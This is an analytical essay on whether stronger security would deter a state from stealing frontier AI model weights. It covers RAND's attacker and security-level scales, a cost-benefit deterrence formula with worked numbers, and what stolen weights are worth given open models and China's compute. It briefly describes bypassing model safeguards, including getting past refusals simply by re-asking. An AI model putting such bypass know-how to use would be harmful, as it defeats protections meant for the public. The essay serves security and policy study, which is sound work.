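# Whether higher attacker costs would change a state's decision to steal frontier AI weights

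## The decision, the attackers and the known record

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of them, stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run and alter the model. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and some of their competitors keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so a foreign government that wants to run one of these models itself would have to copy the file in secret.

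Developers can make frontier AI weights harder to steal, but it is less clear that they can raise the cost enough for a hostile state to decide against the theft. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen frontier weights, so any answer has to rely largely on analogies with other espionage.

### What a thief gets

Much of the later work on the subject takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, a non-profit US research organisation. The study focuses on weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: computing power, training data and improvements to the training method. A thief avoids those expenses but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts, which engineers choose before training). RAND judged the architecture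 harder to keep secret than the weights.

The study's figures date from the GPT-4 era. Training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens, or word fragments, with a trained model cost less than half a cent. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo argued that stealing a model probably saves a lot more than the direct training cost, which leaves out talent and infrastructure. The prices are old, but a state's decision depends on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one.

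A state that steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and ban accounts. When a developer publishes its weights, people can run the model on their own machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that this limits how well anyone can monitor misuse. The same is true of a stolen copy. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described the safeguards on openly published models as "effectively meaningless" because the holder can bypass them. A state with stolen weights could bypass them too, and could train the model further for its own purposes.

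Someone who steals weights takes a copy, and the company keeps the original. The company can go on serving its customers and may not notice the theft unless its monitoring catches the copying. It also cannot get the copy back. It has lost exclusive possession of the weights, so it can no longer be sure who else is running the model.

The size of the weights gives the defender one physical advantage. RAND said frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which is hard to move out of a network unseen, and observed that most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how used to build a model, are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later companion study from RAND, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

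### Five classes of attack, five levels of protection

RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. The table takes its resource figures for OC2 secondhand from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which reuses the scale.

| Class | Kind of operation | Who or what it covers | What the matching security level promises |
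|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1: likely to thwart them |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One proficient person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to thwart most |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to thwart them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies; the top nations, able to run more than 100 such operations a year | SL4: likely to thwart most |
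| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top institutions | About 1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most |

The scale grades operations, not countries. A top-tier state, meaning one that can mount an OC5 operation, also runs hundreds of OC4 operations and reserves OC5 for a handful of targets. It therefore decides both whether to go after a laboratory's weights and whether to use an OC5 operation to do so. SL4 might defeat an OC4 attempt and still leave the weights exposed to a state that wants them enough to mount an OC5 operation.

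RAND's OC5 class covers operations by people whose skills in computing, human intelligence and physical break-ins are years ahead of anything public, and who use infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. The $1 billion is an upper limit for the class, not an estimate of what stealing a set of weights would cost.

The 2024 report that defines the security levels describes SL1 to SL4 as each "likely" to thwart all or most of the relevant attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. It also says that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which requires, among other things, keeping weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, though they would have limited connectivity and fixed software. According to the *International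 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public security commitment.

RAND asked experts to score the feasibility of 38 methods of attack for each class of operation, and it defined feasibility to include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks. A low score can therefore mean that an attacker couldn't use the method or that it wouldn't choose to. RAND's security levels rest partly on these scores, so they already include some guesswork about what attackers will choose to do. This means a reader can't treat the levels as a pure measure of difficulty and use them to predict whether an attacker would be deterred.

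### Denial, punishment and what counts as success

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail or to require too much money and effort, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction during the Cold War, and Joseph Nye applied it to cyberspace in a 2016 article. Stronger protection of weights deters mainly by denial. It also supports punishment when it helps detect an intrusion and trace it to the attacker, because a government cannot retaliate without knowing that an intrusion happened and who was responsible.

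If a laboratory improves its security and no theft follows, the state may not have tried to steal the weights. That is deterrence only if the improved security is the reason it didn't try. The state may never have wanted the weights, or may have lacked the chips to run them.

A state that tries to steal the weights and fails has been stopped but not deterred. The weights are safe, which is what the laboratory cares about, but the state judged the attempt worth making and may do so again next month, perhaps knowing the network better. The security levels describe this kind of success, because they concern thwarting an operation rather than preventing the decision to launch it.

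The state may instead have gone after the same capabilities by another route, such as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) warned that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These are companies rather than states, and there is no evidence that strong security around the weights drove them to it. But if a state did switch to distillation for that reason, the laboratory would have protected its weights and still lost some of the capabilities that made them valuable.

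From outside, all three look alike: no announcement, no model turning up where it shouldn't. So does a successful theft that nobody has noticed.

### The known record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. News coverage into November 2026 shows no confirmed case since, but that does not prove there was none.

RAND counted at least one past case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. It did not attribute either leak to a state.

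The closest recent case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs mostly open AI models for business customers and isn't a frontier developer. In early October 2026 it disclosed that someone had used internal credentials to get into customer accounts. It first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, but later acknowledged an "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. A second intrusion came on 23 and 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The attackers reached tens of thousands of files and remain unidentified, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

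Inc. Russia, a business publication, writes that Fireworks' statement of 9 November lists model weights among the compromised data. This is a single second-hand account, and it may refer to the same incomplete models. Anyone can already download the original weights of an open model, so any loss would probably be of customers' adapted versions. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Fireworks suspects a financial motive, reselling access to language models. The episode is good evidence that partly built models at a supplier can be within reach of ordinary criminals, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about states and frontier weights.

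A second case has a possible link to a state, but not to weights. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October 2026. He hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the complaint summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege contact with the Saudi royal family and say a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which the engineer's wife and son left the country. These are allegations, and the announced charge concerns intercepting conversations. If they are true, somebody wanted to hear what executives were saying about technology and strategy, and stronger protection of the weight file would not have prevented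 the recording.

The rest of the record consists mostly of concerns about security. Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the laboratories on 30 September 2026, but his letter doesn't establish that anyone stole anything. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who described staff warnings that controls were lax enough for foreign governments to obtain sensitive information with relative ease. The company replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies are already inside the two companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for that figure, and spies could work there without having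 copied any weights.

Most intelligence professionals would probably give little weight to the lack of public reports of a state stealing frontier weights, if the people RAND interviewed are typical. Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups also go undiscovered for years. The public record is therefore about as consistent with a recent successful theft as with states holding back.

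### The argument to be tested

The known record can't establish whether better defence would deter states from stealing frontier AI weights, so the argument that it would has to rely on reasoning from four premises.

1. A state weighs what the weights are worth to it against what the operation would cost. The cost includes money and skilled people, the tools it would lose on discovery, and the diplomatic trouble that might follow.

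2. Better defence can raise that cost. By how much depends on what the attacker already owns. RAND warns that for a state with standing teams and tools the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more operation, is much lower than the cost of building the capability from nothing.

3. Some level of defence that a developer could build, and still do business behind, raises the cost above the value. This asks a lot if *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is right that a theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. The experts whom RAND consulted were also far apart on what defence can do: some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

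4. When the cost exceeds the value, the state abstains. It doesn't misjudge its odds, or go ahead anyway for fear that a rival will get the weights first.

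## A simple model of when a state would attempt the theft

The first of these premises, that a state weighs the value of the weights against the cost of the operation, fits on one line. A state attempts the theft when

p × V > C + d × (B + a × D)

The left side is the expected gain, which is the chance of success, p, times the value of the weights, V. The right side is the expected cost. The state spends C whatever happens. With probability d, the victim detects the operation and the state loses tools worth B. If the victim can also identify who was responsible, which has probability a, the state suffers punishment worth D.

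*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker facing much the same choice, adapting a weapons model that dates back to RAND around 1951. The attacker compares the expected gain from a breach with the cost of the effort. The rule here has more terms because a state also risks its tools and its relations with the victim's government.

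### What the symbols stand for

V is the value the weights add beyond the state's next-best route to the same capabilities. If the weights would be worth $10 billion to a state with no alternative, but the state could get $7 billion of that value cheaply through distillation, V is $3 billion. Canadian law contains a similar test. According to Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, it allows foreign cyber operations only where other means could not reasonably achieve the objective.

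C is the marginal cost of the operation plus its opportunity cost, meaning what the same staff and tools would have achieved against another target. For a state with standing teams, the opportunity cost may well be the larger of the two.

B depends on how long the tools would have stayed useful, so a state loses little by exposing a flaw that the vendor was about to fix anyway. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a state should use a cyber tool if using it now may mean not having it later. The model describes a tool by its stealth, which is its ability to stay undiscovered when used, and its persistence, which is its ability to stay undiscovered when not used (explained in plain terms in the University of Michigan's *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*). In the rule above, stealth lowers d and persistence raises B.

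Attribution, a, matters only after detection. In the early 2000s, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from US military networks, in a breach later known as Titan Rain, and the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains this by uncertainty about who was responsible. Yet US media reported in 2005 that investigators had traced the campaign to the Chinese army (Godefrey 2022, *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*), so attribution may be firm enough for newspapers to report but too uncertain for a government to act on.

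*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with several possible attackers and one defender. The defender wants to punish only the guilty attacker but has only a noisy signal of who that is. In the model, detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the extra attacks are hard to trace. The rule above leaves out this effect because it treats d and a as separate numbers.

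### An illustrative case

The following numbers illustrate the rule and are not estimates. Suppose V is $10 billion, C is $0.2 billion, d is 0.5, B is $0.3 billion, a is 0.5, and D is $2 billion.

If the attempt is detected, the expected punishment is 0.5 × $2 billion, or $1 billion, and the lost tools bring the total to $1.3 billion. The chance of detection is 50%, so this adds $0.65 billion to C, for an expected cost of $0.85 billion. Dividing by V gives a break-even success probability of 8.5%, below which the attempt isn't worth its expected cost.

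If the state thinks it has a 50% chance of success, its expected gain is $5 billion, nearly six times the expected cost. To deter it by raising C alone, the defender would have to raise C above $4.35 billion, which is about 22 times its starting value and more than four times the $1 billion upper limit that RAND gives for an OC5 operation. Cutting the chance of success to 5% would also deter the state, because its expected gain would fall to $0.5 billion, below the expected cost.

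The odds of success matter most because they multiply the largest number in the calculation. Each percentage point off p cuts the expected gain by $100 million. Detection and punishment matter less with these numbers. Even if the victim were certain to detect the operation and identify the state, the expected cost would reach only $2.5 billion, half the expected gain. With the original chances of detection and attribution, D would have to exceed $18.6 billion to deter the theft.

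The conclusion changes with V. The next table keeps every other number the same.

| V | Break-even chance of success | C needed to deter at p = 50% | Does p = 5% deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 85% | None beyond the existing $0.2 billion | Yes |
| $10 billion | 8.5% | $4.35 billion (22 times the start) | Yes |
| $50 billion | 1.7% | $24.35 billion (122 times the start) | No |

If the weights are worth $1 billion to the state, it would not attempt the theft at a 50% chance of success. It would at 90%, but raising C by a little over $50 million would then deter it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) makes the general point that higher acquisition costs affect actors near the margin. If the weights are worth $50 billion, even a 5% chance is attractive, and the defender has to get the chance of success below roughly one in 60 to deter an attempt. RAND's SL5 would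 not guarantee that, because a defence that thwarts most OC5 operations could still let one in ten through.

Cutting the odds from 50% to 5% is a tenfold reduction, and the rule does not include what the defender pays for it. The rule therefore does not show that lowering the odds is easier than raising the attacker's cost. Ebel and Mitra use several curves for how spending reduces the chance of a breach. In the simplest, each halving costs twice as much as the one before, so the last few percentage points cost the most to remove. These curves are assumptions chosen for mathematical convenience, not measurements of any laboratory.

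The attacker can also spend more to regain some of its lost chance of success. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a defender and an attacker who both invest in AI for cyber operations. In that model, the defender's spending raises the attacker's return on investment, because the attacker's AI has more defence to erode. A state facing a better-protected laboratory might therefore respond with a larger operation, accepting a higher C for a higher p.

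Detection can also affect p if it comes early enough for the laboratory to stop the copying. An alarm a month after the theft can only expose the state to punishment and the loss of its tools. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, separate spending on finding flaws before an attack from spending on repairs afterwards. They study attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, rather than weight theft. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely. With weights, a shorter compromise helps only if it ends before the thief has a usable copy.

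### More than one attempt

A state that fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, this is about 40% for ten attempts and 51% for fourteen. A laboratory may therefore be more likely than not to lose its weights to a state that keeps trying, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

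But the state has to pay for those tries. In the base case, each one costs an expected $0.85 billion and brings in an expected $0.5 billion, so repeating it on the same terms adds to the expected loss. Repeated attempts are worthwhile only if something improves between them. Later attempts may be cheaper because the team reuses its preparation, or more likely to succeed because the team has learned how the network works.

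Learning from failed attempts can be enough to change the decision. Suppose the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points with each failure. The state then has about a 78% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If it stops once it has the weights, its expected gain is about $7.8 billion against an expected cost of about $5.6 billion. The first attempt would lose money on average if made alone, but it is worth making because a failure improves the odds of later attempts. Cutting p to 5% therefore deters the state in the base case only if p stays near 5% after failures.

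The defender can interrupt this learning by changing its systems. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* includes a model of an attacker trying to tell real machines from decoys. The attacker's chance of identifying the real ones rises quickly at first and then more slowly, until the defender rearranges the network and the attacker has to start again. If a laboratory leaves its systems unchanged for a year, an intruder can keep using what it learns about them throughout that time.

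Repeated testing helps the defender for the same mathematical reason that repeated attempts help the attacker. Majumdar and Chavan show that if each round of testing has at least a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, the flaw has at most a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds. This assumes that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them. If the system keeps growing, there can always be some flaw open, even if testers eventually find each one. Frontier laboratories change their systems constantly, so their situation seems closer to this second case.

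The 40% figure also assumes that the ten attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being detected, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is less than one in a thousand, so the laboratory would probably have changed its defences long before the tenth. And if all ten attempts rely on the same flaw, fixing that flaw can block them all.

Ebel and Mitra let the attacker choose how many independent tries to pay for in advance. With $10 billion at stake and $0.85 billion as the cost of each try, their formulas give the following results:

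| Chance of success per try | Tries the attacker pays for | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 88% |
| 21% | 4.3 | 64% |
| 10% | 2.0 | 19% |
| Below about 8% | None | 0% |

Fractions of an attempt represent smaller efforts, so the threshold here is slightly below 8.5%. Moderately better defence leads to more attempts, because the attacker needs more of them to have a good chance of success. The attacker starts to give up only when the odds are poor. The overall chance of theft falls throughout, so more intrusion attempts after a laboratory tightens its security do not by themselves show that the work failed.

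Ebel and Mitra call the effort needed to deter all attacks the "Price of Deterrence". In their model, the defender sometimes does better with less effort or none, depending on how its own potential loss compares with the attacker's potential gain and on how vulnerable it was to begin with. An AI company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so its commercial loss could be much smaller than the gain to a rival state or the harm to the company's own country. The company might then rationally choose a level of security too low to deter the theft.

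### Whether states decide this way

According to the Belfer Center's *Bilateral Consequences of Compromised Intelligence Operations, 1985-2020*, agencies typically use a grid that rates each combination of a bad outcome's likelihood and severity from low to extreme. Officials then argue about whether the national interest justifies the risk. This is a rough version of the model's comparison in words, since no cabinet is likely to estimate V in dollars and multiply it by p.

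The grid is coarse, though, and rates an outcome with minor consequences "moderate" whether it is possible, likely or almost certain. Of the 174 exposed operations in the Belfer Center's study, only 26 had consequences worse than minor. If officials expect an exposed theft to turn out like the other 148, a laboratory could greatly improve its chances of detecting one without changing the rating. In the formula, the same improvement would always change the result. We can only guess how closely Chinese or Russian services follow such a grid.

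A more basic objection comes from Godefrey, a UK government analyst writing in the CIA's journal, who argues that intelligence agencies cannot be deterred from cyber espionage because they could not do their job without it, and that governments should try to shape how rivals spy. He is probably right about espionage as a whole. But deterring the theft of weights only requires that an agency choose another target, and even an agency that will never stop spying has to choose among targets, because a team assigned to a laboratory cannot work on something else.

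The people who decide may also not bear the full cost. World Politics Review's *Don't Rush to Judge the CIA's Covert Cyber Offensive* discusses a reported presidential directive that gave the CIA more freedom to plan and launch cyberattacks, and says it was unclear whether some of them needed further White House authorisation. Those operations were attacks on infrastructure and leaks of stolen documents, not espionage to obtain technology, but a spy agency with similar freedom might leave the diplomatic damage for the foreign ministry to handle. If the agency ignored D altogether, its expected cost in the base case would be $0.35 billion and its break-even chance of success 3.5%. It would therefore attempt the theft at a 5% chance of success, even though the state as a whole would expect to lose.

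The agency does bear some of the damage. In the Belfer Center's framework, ministers and agency heads often personally face the fallout from operations with critical consequences. Political leaders would probably also want a say in anything that used as much of a service's capacity as an OC5 operation. The agency's interests are likely to differ most from the state's in cheaper operations that need no special approval.

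The attacker doesn't know p, so it acts on its own estimate, which may be badly wrong. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) analyses a game in which a defender who moves first can deter attack completely by bringing every vulnerable site up to a threshold level of security. The attacker in that game sees the defences before choosing. But a state can see little of a laboratory's internal security from outside, and defences it can't see can't influence its decision to launch an operation, though they may still stop it.

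Models can also err by assuming too little knowledge. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) criticises one model of persistent intrusions for assuming that attackers don't know which machines they have compromised and that defenders know nothing about the state of their own systems. Real attackers learn a good deal once they are inside, so a state can scout before it commits to a full operation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the laboratory is weak, giving the state a 41% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it is strong, giving the state a 1% chance. The average is 5%, so a blind attempt in the base case isn't worthwhile. But if the state could learn which is true for $100 million, without being noticed, and then attack only a weak laboratory, it would gain about $225 million on average. Uncertainty about p may therefore deter a cautious state from a full operation while giving it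 a reason to break in and scout.

Mistaken beliefs can also work in the defender's favour. In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s, Jervis describes how British officials in the 1930s overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. Fear of German bombing deterred them far more than German capabilities justified. A state could likewise overestimate a laboratory's security and decide not to attempt the theft. The laboratory would be unwise to rely on this, since one successful probe could correct the mistake.

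Jervis also doubts that the defender will understand what the attacker fears. Governments trying to deter a rival tend to assume that it is tempted by gains it could comfortably do without. He argues that Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 instead expected inaction to erode their position drastically, so they acted even though they knew that some kind of war would follow. Lebow and Stein, in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, likewise report that leaders who take risks simply to maximise their gains are relatively uncommon, and that those who start conflicts usually weigh factors that deterrence theories leave out. Both works concern the use of force, where both sides' stakes are much larger than in an espionage case.

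Part of this objection is about the size of V. A state that expects to gain $10 billion with the weights and to lose $20 billion without them should value them at $30 billion, which lowers the break-even chance of success in the base case to 2.8%. An outsider who counted only the gain would think a 5% chance of success was low enough to deter the state.

People may accept a bad bet to avoid a certain loss. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* quotes the political scientist Jack Levy on an experiment in which 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000. The gamble's expected loss was $3,200, about 7% more than the certain loss. In the base case, a state that attempted the theft with a 5% chance of success would be accepting an expected cost 70% above its expected gain. The experiment doesn't show that people would accept a bet that bad, but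 leaders who believed their country was about to fall permanently behind might.

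## What stolen weights are worth to a state

The illustrative case set V, the value of the stolen weights to the state, at $10 billion only to show how the arithmetic works. But whether a given defence would deter the state depended heavily on that figure.

A state that steals weights avoids the cost of developing the model and gets it months earlier than it otherwise would. It may also get abilities that the developer withholds from the public, a model without safeguards, or a tool that speeds up its own AI research. Adding these benefits together would count some of them twice. A state pays for training to have a model sooner, so the money saved and the months gained are partly the same benefit.

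### Money saved and months gained

The training costs that RAND cited are years old, and Nevo said in the 80,000 Hours interview that costs were rising rapidly. But stealing weights saves a state only what it would otherwise have spent on training. A state without the chips to train a frontier model would not have paid for training, so theft gives it a model it couldn't otherwise have had.

The saving also shrinks quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year because algorithms and chips improve. At that rate, a model that costs $2 billion to train today would cost $1 billion to match in six months.

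By then the state may not need to train anything, because open models follow closely behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. This test is generous to open models, which have to come out ahead in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

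Six months may underestimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and its comparison leaves out closed models that companies haven't released. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it adds that testing open models through outside hosting services may make them look worse than they are.

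*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag on cyber abilities alone. The best open model was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as a Claude model from February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these simulations as a Claude model from the previous November, a lag of seven months. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and none includes defenders who fight back. AISI's tests of models from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

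More recent figures are similar, and six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months as of October 2026, with a newer Z.ai model as the leading open one. 80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

A short lag between closed and open models limits the value of stolen weights, because the advantage they give starts shrinking immediately. Suppose a closed model is six months ahead of the best open one at release, and the lead then falls steadily to zero. A state that takes three months to steal the weights and get them running starts with half the lead and keeps it for half as long, so it gets a quarter of the benefit it would have had on release day. A state that had the model running three months before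 release would start nine months ahead and get more than twice the release-day benefit.

A state could make the advantage from stolen weights last longer by using the model to train better ones. That takes more chips and more skill than running it.

### Abilities that nobody sells

If a developer sells access to a model, a foreign state can often buy that access through a front company. The state then needs the weights only to escape the developer's monitoring and refusals. Some abilities, such as the strongest cyber functions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, aren't for sale to the general public. The state's alternative to stealing the weights for these abilities is to use an open model or its own staff.

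AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and says its lag figures don't predict whether open models will repeat them. The best early evidence concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, found it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it beat GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels of a test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. But Kimi K3 came out three months after the April jump, so an ordinary lag of four to seven months would explain the result. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model as good as Mythos within months.

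Open models can already do some of this work. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A state that only wants to exploit the delay before users receive security updates doesn't need to steal weights.

The lack of safeguards is probably worth less to a top-tier state than to a weaker attacker. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A major power that wanted such weapons could employ experts. The safeguards on open models are also weak. AISI got round the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, by asking again, and Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks without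 refusing. The thief therefore gains an unrestricted model that is several months ahead of the unrestricted models it could download.

### The case that weights are worth little

Developers can make a model more capable by using more computing power to train it, or by letting it use more each time it answers a question. Ord considers a scenario in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the computing power per answer grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which keeps falling. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and at anything like the scale of today's leading services, running it would cost much more than the theft had saved.

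Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and a state would spend $8 billion running it. Stealing the weights would save the state a fifth of the total. If the state would spend only $50 million running the model, the theft would save nearly 98%.

The theft saves $2 billion in both cases, though high running costs make that a smaller share of the budget. High running costs also lower the value of the weights, because a state will not run an expensive model for tasks that are worth less than the computing power. In Ord's scenario, the weights are less valuable mostly because of the plateau in training.

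That plateau has not clearly arrived. Bengio and colleagues report that more computing power for initial training still improves models. According to Epoch AI's data, xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 with about 24 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, although Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative.

Ord describes a second scenario, in which developers use the extra computing power during training. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played thousands of games against itself, searching many moves ahead before each move. It then trained its basic network to predict the moves that the search had found. Repeating this made the network much stronger even without searching. A developer that trains a language model in a similar way stores the results of the computation in the weights, and a thief gets those results without paying for the computation. Ord expects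 developers to use extra computing power both in training and when running models, so his argument implies that weights will be worth less for some models and more for others.

The commercial case for theft looks weak. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't profit by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the model was still secret, the developer could release it and undercut the thief. Selling access would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase and then check whether a suspicious service gives it. The thief might instead sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts this too, since the buyer could wait a few months for an open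 model.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) strengthen his point in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They write that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annual revenue of more than $65 billion. A state that wanted to help its software industry could get most of this capability by downloading them.

Banerjee also thinks that weights alone reveal little about how to build the next model. They show the architecture but not the training methods, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents that a thief could get it to repeat. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of these training secrets too. If so, the secrets may be worth more than the weights, but V shouldn't include them if the state could have taken them without stealing the weights.

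The same doubt applies to military use. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) say that either models are not yet capable enough for their output to change the foundations of national power, or nobody has found out how to use them that way. This admission is more credible because OpenAI has an interest in people seeing AI as strategically important. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb the technology. An army that can't make good use of a free model won't gain much from stealing a better one.

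### How much computing power the thief needs

Most of the argument that stolen weights are worth little to a state is about large-scale use. The counterargument is that a state may need only a few copies, and that computing power would hardly limit such use by China, the state for which the best estimates exist.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is about an eighth of the world's total and includes legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rented capacity. More than a third of it is rented abroad, and loading stolen American weights onto rented computers that belong to an American company would be risky for a state. The capacity inside China equals about 1.8 million H100s.

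A second ChinaTalk article reached the same total by estimating how much work China's AI systems do. But this agreement depends on ChinaTalk's assumption that a fifth of all the chips are busy at any moment. Changing this to a tenth would double the total to 5.6 million.

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16 to one, probably because it counts different things. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's figure for all of China.

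Export controls will probably keep China well behind the United States in AI computing power for some years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks fast memory. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. China therefore couldn't use a stolen model to compete with American companies for the world's customers.

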